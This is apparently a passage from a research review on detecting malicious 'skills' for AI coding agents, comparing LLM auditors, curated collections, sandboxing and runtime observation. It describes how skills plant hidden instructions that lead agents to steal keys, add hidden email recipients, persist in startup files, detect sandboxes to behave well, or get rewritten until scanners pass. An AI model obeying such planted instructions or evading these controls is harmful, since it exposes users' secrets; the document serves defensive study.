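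Tencent made both the auditor and the test, so these scores are worth comparing with other people's. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports scores on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills that its researchers checked by hand. Many of the benign skills were among the most-installed on ClawHub. All the results below are for AI-Infra-Guard. The false-positive rates for this study and for Yang and colleagues were calculated from their other published scores.

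| Tested by | Test set | Model | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | SkillTrustBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 6.6% |
| Tencent | SkillTrustBench | GPT-5.5 | 99.0% | 18.7% |
| Tencent | SkillTrustBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.2% | 3.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | SkillTrustBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | SkillTrustBench | GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 10.7% |
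| Ou and colleagues | SkillTrustBench | Gemma 4 (small) | 90.2% | 23.7% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | Its own | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6% | 13.7% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | Its own | GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 23.9% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash allows the fairest comparison, because both Tencent and an outside group, Yang and colleagues, used it on SkillTrustBench. Yang and colleagues found slightly lower recall and about twice the rate of false alarms. Differences in method may explain some of the gap. Yang and colleagues drew a different sample, left out suspicious skills and counted a skill as blocked only if it scored 60 or less, while Tencent ran a beta version of its software.

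In every outside test in the table, AI-Infra-Guard caught at least nine in ten malicious skills. But its recall depends heavily on the model it uses. With three other models in *From Instructions to Exploits*, it caught between 61.5% and 88.0%, and it averaged 84.3% across all five models. The false alarm rate in the outside tests ranged from 7% to 24%. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found that existing scanners reduced false alarms only by missing many more attacks.

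Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are among the most capable models in any of these tests, and more capable ones have since come out. The newer models will probably produce better audits, but a more capable model does not always score higher. GPT-5.5 came last of the nine models in Tencent's ranking because it raised so many false alarms. A better prompt might have corrected that, as it did for GPT-5.4 in skill-vetter, but Tencent gave every model the same instructions.

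### Malicious skills found on live hubs

Benchmarks measure how well an auditor recognises known attacks. Etteib and colleagues instead looked for unknown ones by scanning 134,934 skills from LobeHub, skills.sh and ClawHub with a system called Locate-and-Judge.

Locate-and-Judge first splits a skill's text into passages (paragraphs, list items, blocks of code and so on). A very small language model then reads the whole text, and the software measures how much attention it gives each passage. Attention here means the numbers inside the model that determine how much each part of a text influences how the model processes the rest. The idea is that an agent will only obey a hidden instruction that draws its attention, so it should rank high even among many legitimate instructions. The software sends the five highest-ranked passages to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which judges whether any of them is malicious.

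Judging the whole collection cost about $34. Etteib and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4-Flash read every skill in full, which cost about $76. Two of the researchers then reviewed 359 skills that the scans had flagged and confirmed 131 as malicious. Of these, 82 were disguised as useful tools. One was presented as a way to prepare a software project for release, but it collected every file likely to contain passwords or keys and uploaded them to a destination described as "team shared storage", without asking the user to confirm.

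Locate-and-Judge caught 109 of the 131 malicious skills, while the full reading caught 81, including the 22 that Locate-and-Judge missed. The full reading did especially badly on the disguised skills, catching 37 of 82 compared with 68 for Locate-and-Judge. The researchers think long stretches of harmless documentation distracted the model from the attack. If so, an auditor can sometimes do better by giving the model less to read.

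Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83%, but that figure leaves out 121 skills on which the reviewers could not agree and 80 tools for security testing or hacking. The reviewers confirmed 36% of everything they examined as malicious. Nobody reviewed the skills that neither scan flagged, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. It could be large, because the researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. In a laboratory test with the same threshold, Locate-and-Judge caught 11 of 21 malicious skills. It also concentrates on written instructions and was not designed to find attacks in script files.

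*From Instructions to Exploits* describes a search of 66,157 skills that were on ClawHub in April 2026. A language model translated each skill's instructions into short, program-like statements. Fixed rules then traced how data moved through those statements and the skill's scripts, to see, for example, whether a password could reach the network. This flagged 2,473 skills. The researchers ran these in a controlled environment, reviewed the results by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious. Two publishers were responsible for 552 of the 627.

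About three-quarters of the skills flagged in that search were not confirmed as malicious. But people had to examine fewer than 4% of the skills on the hub to find hundreds of attacks. An auditor can be useful for this purpose even when most of its alarms are false.

Some designers try to save money by showing the model even less. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) first searches each skill for 530 suspicious patterns. About two-thirds of skills contain none and skip the model. For the rest, GPT-5.4-mini reads only the text around each match. This reduced the text sent to the model by 77%, and only 1.13% of benign skills raised a false alarm.

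However, SkillGate caught only 76.9% of the 150 malicious skills in its test. On the same benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that skill-scanner caught at least 97% with each of their three models, though with more false alarms. A design like SkillGate also loses much of the benefit of using a model, because an attack in plain prose that matches no pattern never reaches the model. Small models are now cheap enough that a hub has little financial reason to accept this limitation.

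### Evidence from ordinary software packages

Programmers have long faced a similar problem with software packages, the ready-made code they download from public sites. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on packages from PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Each model judged 10 malicious and 93 safe files under several prompts and settings.

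The average F1 ranged from 0.40 for a small version of Gemma 3 to 0.99 for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The models missed more than half of the malicious files in only 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and setting, but in 51% of the combinations, most of the files they flagged were safe. As with skills, the prompt mattered a great deal. A plain request gave an average F1 of 0.74, but adding a few worked examples reduced it to 0.23.

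This suggests that language models can also recognise malicious content in ordinary code, and that they tend to raise false alarms there too. But the test was small and fairly easy. It included only ten malicious files, so each miss lowers recall by ten percentage points, and Ryan and colleagues chose safe packages of no more than 260 lines.

The researchers also asked the models to explain what made 370 malicious packages dangerous by choosing from a list of 47 warning signs. On average, the models found only 41% of the signs present. They were better at detecting what was visible in the code, such as shell commands, than decoy features or names that imitated popular packages. A model can therefore correctly flag a package as malicious and still give an incomplete account of the danger. Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to pick out suspicious packages for people to review,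 but not relying on them to explain what a malicious package does.

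## The case for controlling where skills come from

Trail of Bits, a security company, thinks people should decide whether to install a skill by who wrote it, who approved it and which version it is. In *The sorry state of skill distribution*, Judson and Hess (2026) set out the company's view that a hub cannot make strangers' skills safe by auditing them, because no scan can reliably settle whether a skill is safe. They got malicious skills past every scanner they tried, including those on ClawHub and skills.sh, and needed less than an hour to devise and build three of their four test skills.

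Four skills are too few to estimate a miss rate, and auditors of the same kind caught most of the malicious skills in the benchmarks described above. But the skills in a benchmark are fixed, so those results don't cover the attackers Judson and Hess are worried about, who rewrite a skill after seeing the verdict.

### Why a better scanner would not be enough

Anyone can download Cisco's scanner and run it privately. An attacker can scan a malicious skill, change whatever the scanner flagged and repeat until the skill passes. Judson and Hess call this "unlimited bites at the apple". The hub receives only the version that passed.

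Even a low miss rate gives little protection against repeated attempts. In Yang and colleagues' test, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed 7% of malicious skills. If each new version of an attack had an independent 7% chance of passing, an attacker would have a 52% chance of getting at least one through in ten tries (1 − 0.93¹⁰) and a 90% chance in 32. Real attempts are not independent. An auditor that recognises the underlying attack may catch every version, but an attacker who reads the auditor's findings can improve much faster than by chance.

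Attackers have a harder time testing privately when the scanner runs only on someone else's servers, because the operator can record each attempt. They may still learn the result, though. Vercel, the company behind skills.sh, says in *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* that it publishes the audits on each skill's page. A hub can also rescan skills later, and The Hacker News reported in February 2026 that ClawHub was rescanning all its active skills every day. A skill that passed once might then fail after the scanner improved, but people may already have installed it.

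Judson and Hess also argue that the cost of running models pushes operators to use weaker models and shorten the inputs. Shortening the inputs is the more serious problem, because even the best model cannot detect an attack in text it never receives.

Their other objection, which would hold even if models cost nothing to run, is that the same instruction can be safe in one setting and harmful in another, and the skill's folder may not show which setting applies. The malicious skill that uploaded keys to "team shared storage" is a partial example. Uploading project files to a shared server is routine if the server belongs to the user's employer, but an auditor reading the folder doesn't know who the employer is.

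Judson and Hess found a harder case in Anthropic's skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Each contains a script that makes another program load extra compiled code as it starts. Judson and Hess could hardly imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious, but they think Anthropic probably needed the script to make the program work in a restricted environment. Cisco's scanner gave the script one low and one medium finding, neither of which is enough to block a skill. A stricter scanner would have blocked a legitimate skill from Anthropic. One that allowed the script because of this explanation might also allow it from a stranger, so knowing who wrote the script helps more here than reading it again.

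### Curated collections and fixed versions

Trail of Bits advises against using ClawHub, skills.sh and similar hubs for any agent that works with sensitive material. It recommends that organisations set up curated collections in which named people approve each skill and control its updates.

Trail of Bits runs a curated skills marketplace for its own staff and shares it with the public. Dan Guido, its chief executive, explains in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)* that if employees are told to use skills and plugins but have no safe source, they will "install random stuff". (A plugin is a package that can contain skills and other additions to an agent.) According to Trail of Bits' *Curated Skills Marketplace*, an employee who wants an outside skill can submit it for review, with a link to the original and a note of any changes. Staff read every line of the skill's scripts and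 hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in an agent's work. Employees can also install plugins from ten approved collections, seven of them run by other people or companies, and can ask for more collections to be added.

Approving a skill gives little protection if the author can replace it the next day, so Trail of Bits also recommends pinning, which means installing one fixed version and keeping it until somebody decides to change it. GitHub's *Manage agent skills with GitHub CLI* (2026) describes a tool that lets users pin a skill to a commit, which is a saved state of the author's files, or to a named release. The tool skips pinned skills when it updates the others. If the author has made releases immutable, even someone who takes over the repository cannot alter the existing ones.

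Pinning keeps a skill the same, but it does not make a malicious skill safe. GitHub warns that it does not verify skills and tells users to inspect them before installing. A pinned skill may also fetch new material from the internet when it runs.

Trail of Bits praises one of ClawHub's precautions, which is to accept only certain types of file and refuse compiled programs and archives. Judson and Hess think this rules out many attacks while hardly limiting what a legitimate skill can do. Software can enforce the rule without judging anyone's intent, so an attacker cannot get around it with a persuasive explanation.

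### How a company could admit one skill

Suppose a delivery company's dispatchers want city-forecast, the weather skill that sends a key to forecast-relay.example. One dispatcher sends the link to the two employees who approve skills and explains what the skill is for. The first reviewer copies one commit into the company's private repository and records where it came from. The company needs its own copy of the files because a link to the author's repository could deliver different files later.

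The reviewer then reads SKILL.md and the script and notices the key. Unlike an auditor confined to the folder, the reviewer can look up the weather service's official address. If forecast-relay.example belongs to someone else, the reviewer can reject the skill or rewrite the script to contact the service directly. The reviewer also deletes any file that the skill doesn't need or that nobody can read. The second employee checks the result and approves it.

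If the company has a Team or Enterprise plan for Claude, it can distribute the skill inside a plugin that it manages. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* describes how an account owner connects a private repository and decides whether each plugin is required, installed by default, optional or hidden. On an Enterprise plan, the owner could hide the weather plugin from everyone except the dispatchers. Employees cannot edit a plugin that the company manages.

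The owner can also list the collections from which employees may install plugins. Without such a list, the dispatchers could bypass the reviewers and install city-forecast from a public source. GitHub (2026) offers companies a similar control for its coding assistant, Copilot, as a public preview.

Some of Anthropic's default settings would weaken this arrangement. Automatic syncing is on unless the owner turns it off, so a change to the repository can reach employees without a separate decision to release it. The company should either turn syncing off or require approval for every change to the repository. A new list of permitted collections does not remove collections that employees added earlier or cover plugin files that they upload themselves. The owner has to remove the old collections and turn off user-created skills separately.

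When city-forecast's author releases a new version, the dispatchers keep using the old one until a reviewer has compared the two and approved the change. This protects them if the new version is malicious, but it also delays security fixes.

### Replies from the companies that make scanners

Snyk, a security company whose scanner is one of the three on skills.sh, agrees that many skill scanners give false confidence, but it blames those that search for fixed patterns. *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) describes a test in which a scanner called Skill Defender reported no findings for a skill that secretly sent the computer's name to a remote server. Skill Defender also reported 20 findings against itself, because its own files contained the patterns it searched for. Snyk proposes having a language model work out what a skill is designed to do, and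 continuing to scan after installation.

Unit 42 goes beyond judging a skill's purpose by comparing all of the skill's stated capabilities with everything it does, and fails any skill that does something undisclosed. This would catch many disguised skills, but it would not settle a case like city-forecast if the author declared that the skill sends the key to forecast-relay.example, because the user still wouldn't know who runs the server. Four months after Snyk published its argument, Judson and Hess got malicious skills past Snyk's scanner on skills.sh, although Snyk may have improved the scanner since.

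Cisco makes more modest claims for its scanner, which it calls "best-effort". Trail of Bits contributed a strict mode that checks a skill against the official format and rejects files the scanner cannot read. Trail of Bits also extended the scanner's pattern matching and code analysis to JavaScript and TypeScript, which had received less scrutiny than Python and shell scripts.

Judson and Hess say these improvements are quite limited. A harmful instruction written in plain English can meet the format, and someone would have to write new patterns for every other programming language. The strict mode ensures that the scanner can read the folder's contents, but the scanner still has to classify them correctly.

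The Hacker News reported that OpenClaw's maintainers told users VirusTotal's scans were "not a silver bullet", yet ClawHub automatically approved any skill that VirusTotal's model judged benign. The scanner makers and Trail of Bits therefore agree that a clean scan doesn't prove a skill is safe, but they disagree about whether it is enough for a hub to approve a stranger's skill.

### What curation cannot do

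A curated collection is far smaller than a hub. In November 2026, a directory page for *trailofbits/skills-curated* listed 29 plugins. Vercel's partners had audited more than 60,000 skills. The small selection matters less to a company like Trail of Bits, which has about 140 employees and had already written 201 skills of its own, according to Guido. Someone working alone has no colleagues to approve skills and may need one that no collection includes. Following the advice would then mean doing without the skill, writing it or reviewing a stranger's work unaided.

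Curators also have a lot to read. One reply in *How is this list curated?*, an online discussion about a public list of skills, says that most submissions are automated and that checking one can take much longer than having AI write it. Tired reviewers may miss things. Trail of Bits says that its staff review everything in the collection, but it specifically promises a line-by-line reading only of hooks and scripts. That limit matters because most of the problems in malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' collection were in SKILL.md.

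The reviewers may well use a language model themselves. Guido describes code reviews in which AI does the first pass and a person does the second, though he does not say that Trail of Bits reviews outside skills this way. Using a model here is easier to justify than relying on one to screen skills for a public hub. The attacker may not know which model and prompt the company uses, and so cannot test a malicious skill against them beforehand. A company that admits a few skills a month can also afford to run a strong model on every file. Much of the argument about attackers' private testing and about cost therefore applies to public scanners, but not to every use of a model as an auditor.

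A trusted author can also lose control of an account. If an attacker takes it over after a company has pinned a skill, the approved version does not change. If the takeover comes first, reviewers have to spot the malicious code themselves, and the author's reputation may make them less careful. Trail of Bits is exposed to this risk because it approves whole collections from other authors without specifying versions. Guido says the company also protects itself by isolating its agents by default and making its package managers wait before installing newly released software, which gives other people time to discover an attack.

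## The case for isolation and runtime observation

An attacker can word a harmful instruction in endless ways, and no auditor or human reviewer will recognise them all. But to do damage, a skill must read, change or send something. People who take this third view would rather control those actions than judge the text that leads to them. They rely on isolation, which restricts a skill's access to files, secrets and the network, and on runtime observation, which means running the skill in a controlled environment and judging it by what it does.

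### Stopping the theft of a private key

Suppose a skill called changelog-helper is described as a tool for writing release notes. Its SKILL.md has the agent run a script, which does produce release notes. The script also reads the user's SSH private key, encodes it in Base64 and sends it to notes-sync.example. It then adds a line to the user's shell startup file so that the script runs again whenever the user opens a terminal.

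| Step | Controls that can stop it |
|---|---|
| The agent starts the script | Approval before commands run |
| The script reads the key | A block on reading the SSH folder, or a disposable machine with no key on it |
| The script encodes the key | None |
| The script sends the key away | A list of allowed network addresses |
| The script adds itself to the startup file | A limit on where commands can write |

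The encoding might hide the theft from someone reading the script, but it doesn't help the attacker get past these controls, because the key still has to leave the machine.

Claude Code has a built-in sandbox, which the user has to turn on. It restricts the shell commands that the agent runs and any programs they start. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, so changelog-helper could not change the startup file. The sandbox also blocks writes to the project's own skills folder, so a script cannot plant instructions in another skill there. However, sandboxed commands can still read almost every file on the computer by default, including those that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic supplies no ready-made list of files to protect, so changelog-helper could read the private key unless the user had blocked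 access to the SSH folder.

Users can also withhold secrets from sandboxed commands. Claude Code can remove chosen environment variables before each command runs, or replace a secret with a placeholder. If it uses a placeholder, a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real value only on requests to addresses the user has approved for that secret. The substitution requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. A city-forecast user on Linux, for example, could tie WEATHER_KEY to the weather service's official address, so that a request to forecast-relay.example would carry only the placeholder.

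OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a similar arrangement and warns that any code the agent runs can read a secret placed in its environment, even if the secret came from a secure store. A placeholder keeps a skill from copying a secret but not from misusing it. Even if the user allows a GitHub token to be sent only to GitHub's address, a malicious script could use it there to delete the user's files.

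Network restrictions apply at the next step. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs without network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty list of allowed addresses and, in its manual mode, asks the user when a command needs a new one. The user would see a request to contact notes-sync.example, which has no obvious connection to writing release notes. For its own staff, OpenAI (2026) allows expected addresses, blocks certain others (such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com) and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

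An attacker can get around such a list by using an address that is already on it. Anthropic warns about broad entries such as github.com, where a script could upload the key to the attacker's own account. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the name of the address and does not look inside encrypted traffic. Anthropic advises restricting access to both files and the network, because a script with open network access can send out any file it can read, and a script with open file access can alter other programs that have network access.

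A disposable machine holds only what one task needs, so there is no private key to steal. The user deletes the machine afterwards, which also removes the altered startup file. Codex's cloud version similarly runs tasks in containers that cannot reach the user's computer, and it removes stored secrets before the agent starts work. But OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal anything in a development container, including the Codex login, if the agent runs there without further restrictions.

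Isolating the whole agent is especially useful against malicious skills that contain no scripts. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, while its built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. If the agent followed an instruction in SKILL.md to open a private key with its file-reading tool, a block in the sandbox settings would not stop it. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code inside a container or the company's standalone sandbox software, which isolates these tools too.

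The remaining control, approval, depends on someone noticing that a command is dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one of each tester's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but the approval rate in ordinary use suggests that many people barely read the requests.

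An automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default. The check seems much better than tired users, but it still relies on a model to recognise an attack, and isolation is supposed to remove that need.

### How SkillDetonate watches a skill run

Isolation limits what a malicious skill can do, but it does not show whether a skill is malicious, which a hub needs to know before offering it to others. *Cloak and Detonate* presents SkillDetonate, a program that has an agent follow a suspicious skill's instructions in a sandboxed container and bases its verdict on what happens. Monitoring software records every request to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network.

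When changelog-helper requests the private key, SkillDetonate returns a marker, such as #data1, instead of the real key. If the agent later repeats the marker in a command, SkillDetonate detects that the agent is passing on the secret. Base64, compression or encryption would make the marker unrecognizable, but SkillDetonate can still trace the data because it treats every file a program writes after reading marked data as marked too.

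SkillDetonate reports a skill if marked data reaches a network address that is not on a trusted list, or if the skill writes outside permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source. The script in changelog-helper would break the first rule by sending secrets to notes-sync.example and the second by changing the startup file.

Some skills write new instructions for the agent while they run, so an auditor who reads the original folder cannot see them. SkillDetonate watches for new instruction files in the skill's folder and has the agent follow them as if they had come with the skill. Without this step, SkillDetonate's average detection rate in the main test fell from 96.7% to 74.7%.

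That test used 150 malicious skills built for research, in both original and disguised forms. SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of them on average and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign skills, or about three in 150 tests. Disguises that defeated Cisco's scanner made little difference to SkillDetonate. With its tracking of marked data turned off, SkillDetonate caught almost as many attacks, but its false-positive rate rose to 16%, because harmless skills also open sensitive files and use the network.

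SkillDetonate caught 87.3% of 622 malicious skills from real hubs. The researchers had left out another 81 because they could not reproduce those attacks in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its detection rate would have been about 77%. Cisco's static rules caught 98.6% of the same 622 skills in their undisguised form, 11 percentage points more than SkillDetonate, so watching a skill run is not always the better way to find an ordinary attack. The researchers did not run either tool on benign skills from hubs, so it is unclear how many false alarms each would raise there.

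### SkillSentry and its comparison runs

An agent may open a sensitive file because the user's task requires it, whether or not a skill is installed. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by having the agent do the same task with and without the skill. A language model first reads the skill, works out what its advertised task needs and lists suspicious behaviour to test. For changelog-helper, SkillSentry might place a fake private key in the sandbox. The agent would then do the task four times, with and without the skill, and with and without the key in each case.

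If the agent reads the key only when the skill is installed, the skill is probably the cause. SkillSentry reports a violation only if the agent completed the action, something in the skill's files explains it, and the advertised task did not require it. Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with several scanners, including skill-vetter running on OpenClaw.

| Auditor | Test set | Recall | False-positive rate |
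|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry | SkillTrustBench | 96.1% | 4.2% |
| skill-vetter | SkillTrustBench | 97.5% | 49.5% |
| SkillSentry | MalSkillBench | 94.7% | 2.3% |
| skill-vetter | MalSkillBench | 98.7% | 3.9% |

On MalSkillBench, skill-vetter, which only reads the files, did slightly better overall than SkillSentry, with an F1 of 0.974 compared with 0.964. On SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry raised far fewer false alarms. But skill-vetter's false-positive rate there is surprisingly high, given that Yang and colleagues' scores for it on the same benchmark imply a rate of no more than about 10% with two of their three models. Some of SkillSentry's advantage may therefore come from how Li and colleagues set up skill-vetter or what they counted as a block.

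SkillSentry also depends heavily on reading the skill first. When Li and colleagues had the agent run tasks that weren't guided by that reading, SkillSentry caught only 8% of the malicious skills on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench, because the tasks rarely met the conditions that trigger the attacks. In this design, runtime observation makes a language-model audit more reliable but cannot replace it.

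### Behaviour that a trial never triggers

Most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills happened because the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out, so there was nothing to observe. Other attacks needed a working server, key or account that the sandbox lacked, and a few trials exceeded the 15-minute limit.

A short trial shows only a small part of what most skills can do. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp and ran nearly all of them, mostly once each. About half appeared able to run shell commands, judging by their files, but only about one in twelve was seen doing so during its trial. In one group of skills, a setup script would have permanently changed the agent's configuration, but the agent never ran it because no file in the skill mentioned it.

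Attackers can also write a skill that acts maliciously only under certain conditions. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a skill for summarising reports whose script checked for words such as "continuity" or "archive" before preparing to send the agent's login details to an outside server. In the trial, the agent read the script and refused to run it. The paper's testing system still labelled the skill malicious, because the session record included the code the agent had read, which showed what the script would have done. The system therefore based its verdict on the code, as an ordinary audit would.

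Runtime Skill Audit generates tasks aimed at each skill's riskiest features. On 100 skills, it caught 88% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 8% of the benign ones. Lan and Xiao also tested the attack that worries Trail of Bits, in which someone rewrites a skill until it passes. They rewrote 20 malicious skills over several rounds, each time keeping the version that best evaded static scanners. Two such scanners soon caught none of the skills, while Runtime Skill Audit caught 19 or 20 in every round. This is good evidence that rewording alone doesn't defeat runtime observation, but the rewrites were aimed at static scanners. An attacker targeting Runtime Skill Audit would more likely try to keep the harmful behaviour from appearing during a trial.

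*Cloak and Detonate* warns that a skill could evade detection in a sandbox trial by asking the agent to check whether it is in a sandbox and behave well if so. More realistic sandboxes and repeated trials would make this harder, but no trial can cover every condition an attacker might choose.

A trial that shows no malicious behaviour is weak evidence that a skill is safe. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, even though adding trial results to a model's audit raised its F1 from 0.70 to 0.85 in the paper's test. Some systems report this uncertainty. SkillSentry returns "unresolved" if it cannot test a suspicious behaviour, and *From Instructions to Exploits* counts a trial as inconclusive if the agent refuses, time runs out or the suspicious part never runs.

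Isolation during everyday use doesn't have this weakness. If changelog-helper waited six months before reading the private key, a block on the SSH folder would still stop it, provided the block remained in place. The same is true if the skill downloads its harmful part after someone has reviewed the skill.

### Skills that need both a secret and the network

Restrictions work best when a skill has no legitimate use for what they block. Pandey and colleagues found signs of network access in 31% of the skills they examined, access to credentials in 13%, and both in 397 skills, or about 6%. Blocking either would probably break many of these 397, including tools like clawcall, which must send the user's key to the service that issued it.

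For such a skill, the user has to decide which address may receive which secret. This is easy if the address belongs to a well-known service, but not if it is an unfamiliar one like forecast-relay.example. An allow-list can enforce the user's decision, whether or not it is right.

Some attacks use only the access that a skill needs to do its job. Liu and colleagues found a malicious email skill that added a hidden recipient to outgoing messages. An email skill has to send messages through the user's account, so blocking access to files or network addresses would not have stopped this. A person approving each message might have noticed the extra recipient, if the approval request showed it.

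Runtime auditors have the same difficulty. SkillDetonate would treat clawcall's login as a theft unless the service's address was on the trusted list. SkillSentry uses a language model to judge whether the advertised task requires the action. Without that review, its average false-positive rate rose from 3.2% to 10%. The auditor still has to judge the purpose of these skills, but it can at least judge an action it has observed.

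### What it costs to run and restrict skills

Trials are slower than most audits but still practical for a hub. SkillDetonate took about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill, while Cisco's scanner took 21 seconds in the same tests. At SkillDetonate's speed, testing the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub would take about 151 days in one sandbox, or a day and a half in 100 sandboxes. SkillSentry took about two minutes per skill on SkillTrustBench but used about 195,000 tokens, because it runs each test four times and has a model examine the results.

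For individual users, the main drawback of sandboxing is inconvenience. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Docker, which programmers use to run containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs cannot connect from inside it. Users can exempt such commands from the sandbox, but the commands then run with the user's full access.

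Many users avoid approval prompts by giving the agent broad permission in advance. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that automatically approve certain shell commands. Many of these rules cover broad categories, such as every command that starts a Python program, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. Anthropic's automated check ignores such broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

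These shortcuts can also let commands run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside it, Claude may ask to run the command again outside. If the user has already approved all uses of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, that approval can also cover the second attempt, which then runs without the user being asked. A skill could exploit this by telling the agent to upload a file with curl. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code also runs commands without it by default.

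Users can turn off both behaviours, and companies can do so for all their employees. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex inside a sandbox and does not let them override the setting. People working alone have to find these settings themselves and put up with the commands that then fail.

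## Whether measured accuracy holds for unfamiliar skills

Several auditors catch more than 90% of the malicious skills in benchmarks, and their makers cite this as evidence that audits work. But a skill hub also receives skills that no benchmark contains, from authors nobody has studied. If auditors do much worse on those skills, the published scores are a poor guide to how much to rely on an audit.

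### A classifier that flagged most unfamiliar harmless skills

*MaliciousSkillBench*, from August 2026, tests whether measured accuracy holds for unfamiliar skills. It draws on 13 public collections of skills and security data, 11 of which contained usable malicious skills. After duplicates and 34 texts labelled malicious in one place and benign in another were removed, 9,740 skills remained, of which 7,505 were malicious and 2,235 benign.

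They then trained several simple text classifiers. The best one counts words and pairs of neighbouring words in SKILL.md, and learns from labelled examples which are typical of malicious skills. The researchers scored it by *macro-F1*, the average of its F1 scores for finding malicious skills and for finding benign ones. Because both scores count equally, a classifier cannot score well by calling everything malicious, even though 77% of these skills are.

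| Skills used for testing | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the collection | 0.932 |
| Malicious skills unlike any in training | 0.916 |
| Skills from three sources left out of training | 0.665 |

The classifier's accuracy changed little on new kinds of malicious skill but fell sharply on skills from new sources. On the three unfamiliar sources, it caught 802 of 839 malicious skills (95.6%), but it also flagged 340 of 545 benign skills (62.4%), compared with 9.4% in the random test. These false alarms reduced the F1 for benign skills to 0.521, while the F1 for malicious skills was 0.810.

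This probably happened because the classifier was trained on few styles of benign skill and treated any other style as suspicious. Outside the three sources, about 97% of the benign skills came from a single collection, Tencent's SkillTrustBench.

The 62.4% false-positive rate comes from three unusual sources, so it does not predict the rate on a real hub. SkillHarm supplied 728 of the 839 malicious skills and no benign ones, while another source supplied 455 of the 545 benign skills, many of them about security tools. With equal numbers of malicious and benign skills, the false-positive rate fell to 43.3%, still far above the rate for familiar sources.

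A word counter is also much cruder than a language model. The researchers tested scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA on the same three sources, but used only their static rules. Both sets of rules flagged about 1% of the benign skills. Cisco's caught 2.5% of the malicious skills, and NVIDIA's caught none.

### Language models on the same skills

*SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on the same benchmark. For each skill, the model read the SKILL.md file and a prompt that explained how malicious behaviour differs from legitimate uses of passwords and shell commands. It then returned a probability that the skill was malicious, and 0.5 or more counted as a malicious verdict.

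The researchers also trained their own detector, SkillScreen, a small language model fine-tuned on about 6,800 labelled skills. The table shows the results on two of the benchmark's tests: the main one, in which the malicious skills were unlike any in training, and the one with three unfamiliar sources.

| Detector | Recall, main test | False-positive rate, main test | Recall, new sources | False-positive rate, new sources |
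|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.1% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with eight examples | 87.9% | 2.5% | 60.4% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.9% | 2.9% | 28.8% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.3% | 2.5% | 23.0% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.1% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 21.3% |
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 97.3% | 36.0% |

On the new sources, the trained detector, SkillScreen, still caught attacks but flagged about eleven times as large a share of harmless skills as before. GPT-5.5 raised hardly any false alarms on these sources but missed more than half of the attacks.

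In one of the new sources, all the skills follow the same template, and the malicious and benign versions differ only in their commands. For example, a benign version might report free disk space where a malicious one deletes files. SkillScreen flagged all 180 skills, including the 90 benign ones. GPT-5.5, which read the commands, flagged none of the benign ones.

The label "new sources" is misleading for GPT-5.5, because nobody trained it on the old sources for this test. Its recall fell on the second test because the mix of attacks changed. GPT-5.5 missed 83% of the SkillHarm skills on the main test, but these were only 92 of the 1,500 malicious skills. SkillHarm supplied most of the malicious skills in the second test. When each of nine sources counts equally, GPT-5.5's recall on the main test is 37.9%, compared with 72.1% overall. A single recall figure therefore depends heavily on how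 many skills each source contributes.

Showing GPT-5.5 eight labelled examples cut its miss rate on SkillHarm from 83% to 3% in the main test. However, three of those examples came from the sources that the second test holds back. When all eight came from other sources, the miss rate on the second test fell only to 39.6%. Examples seem to help most when they resemble the attacks the model has to detect, and a hub facing a new kind of attack would have no such examples.

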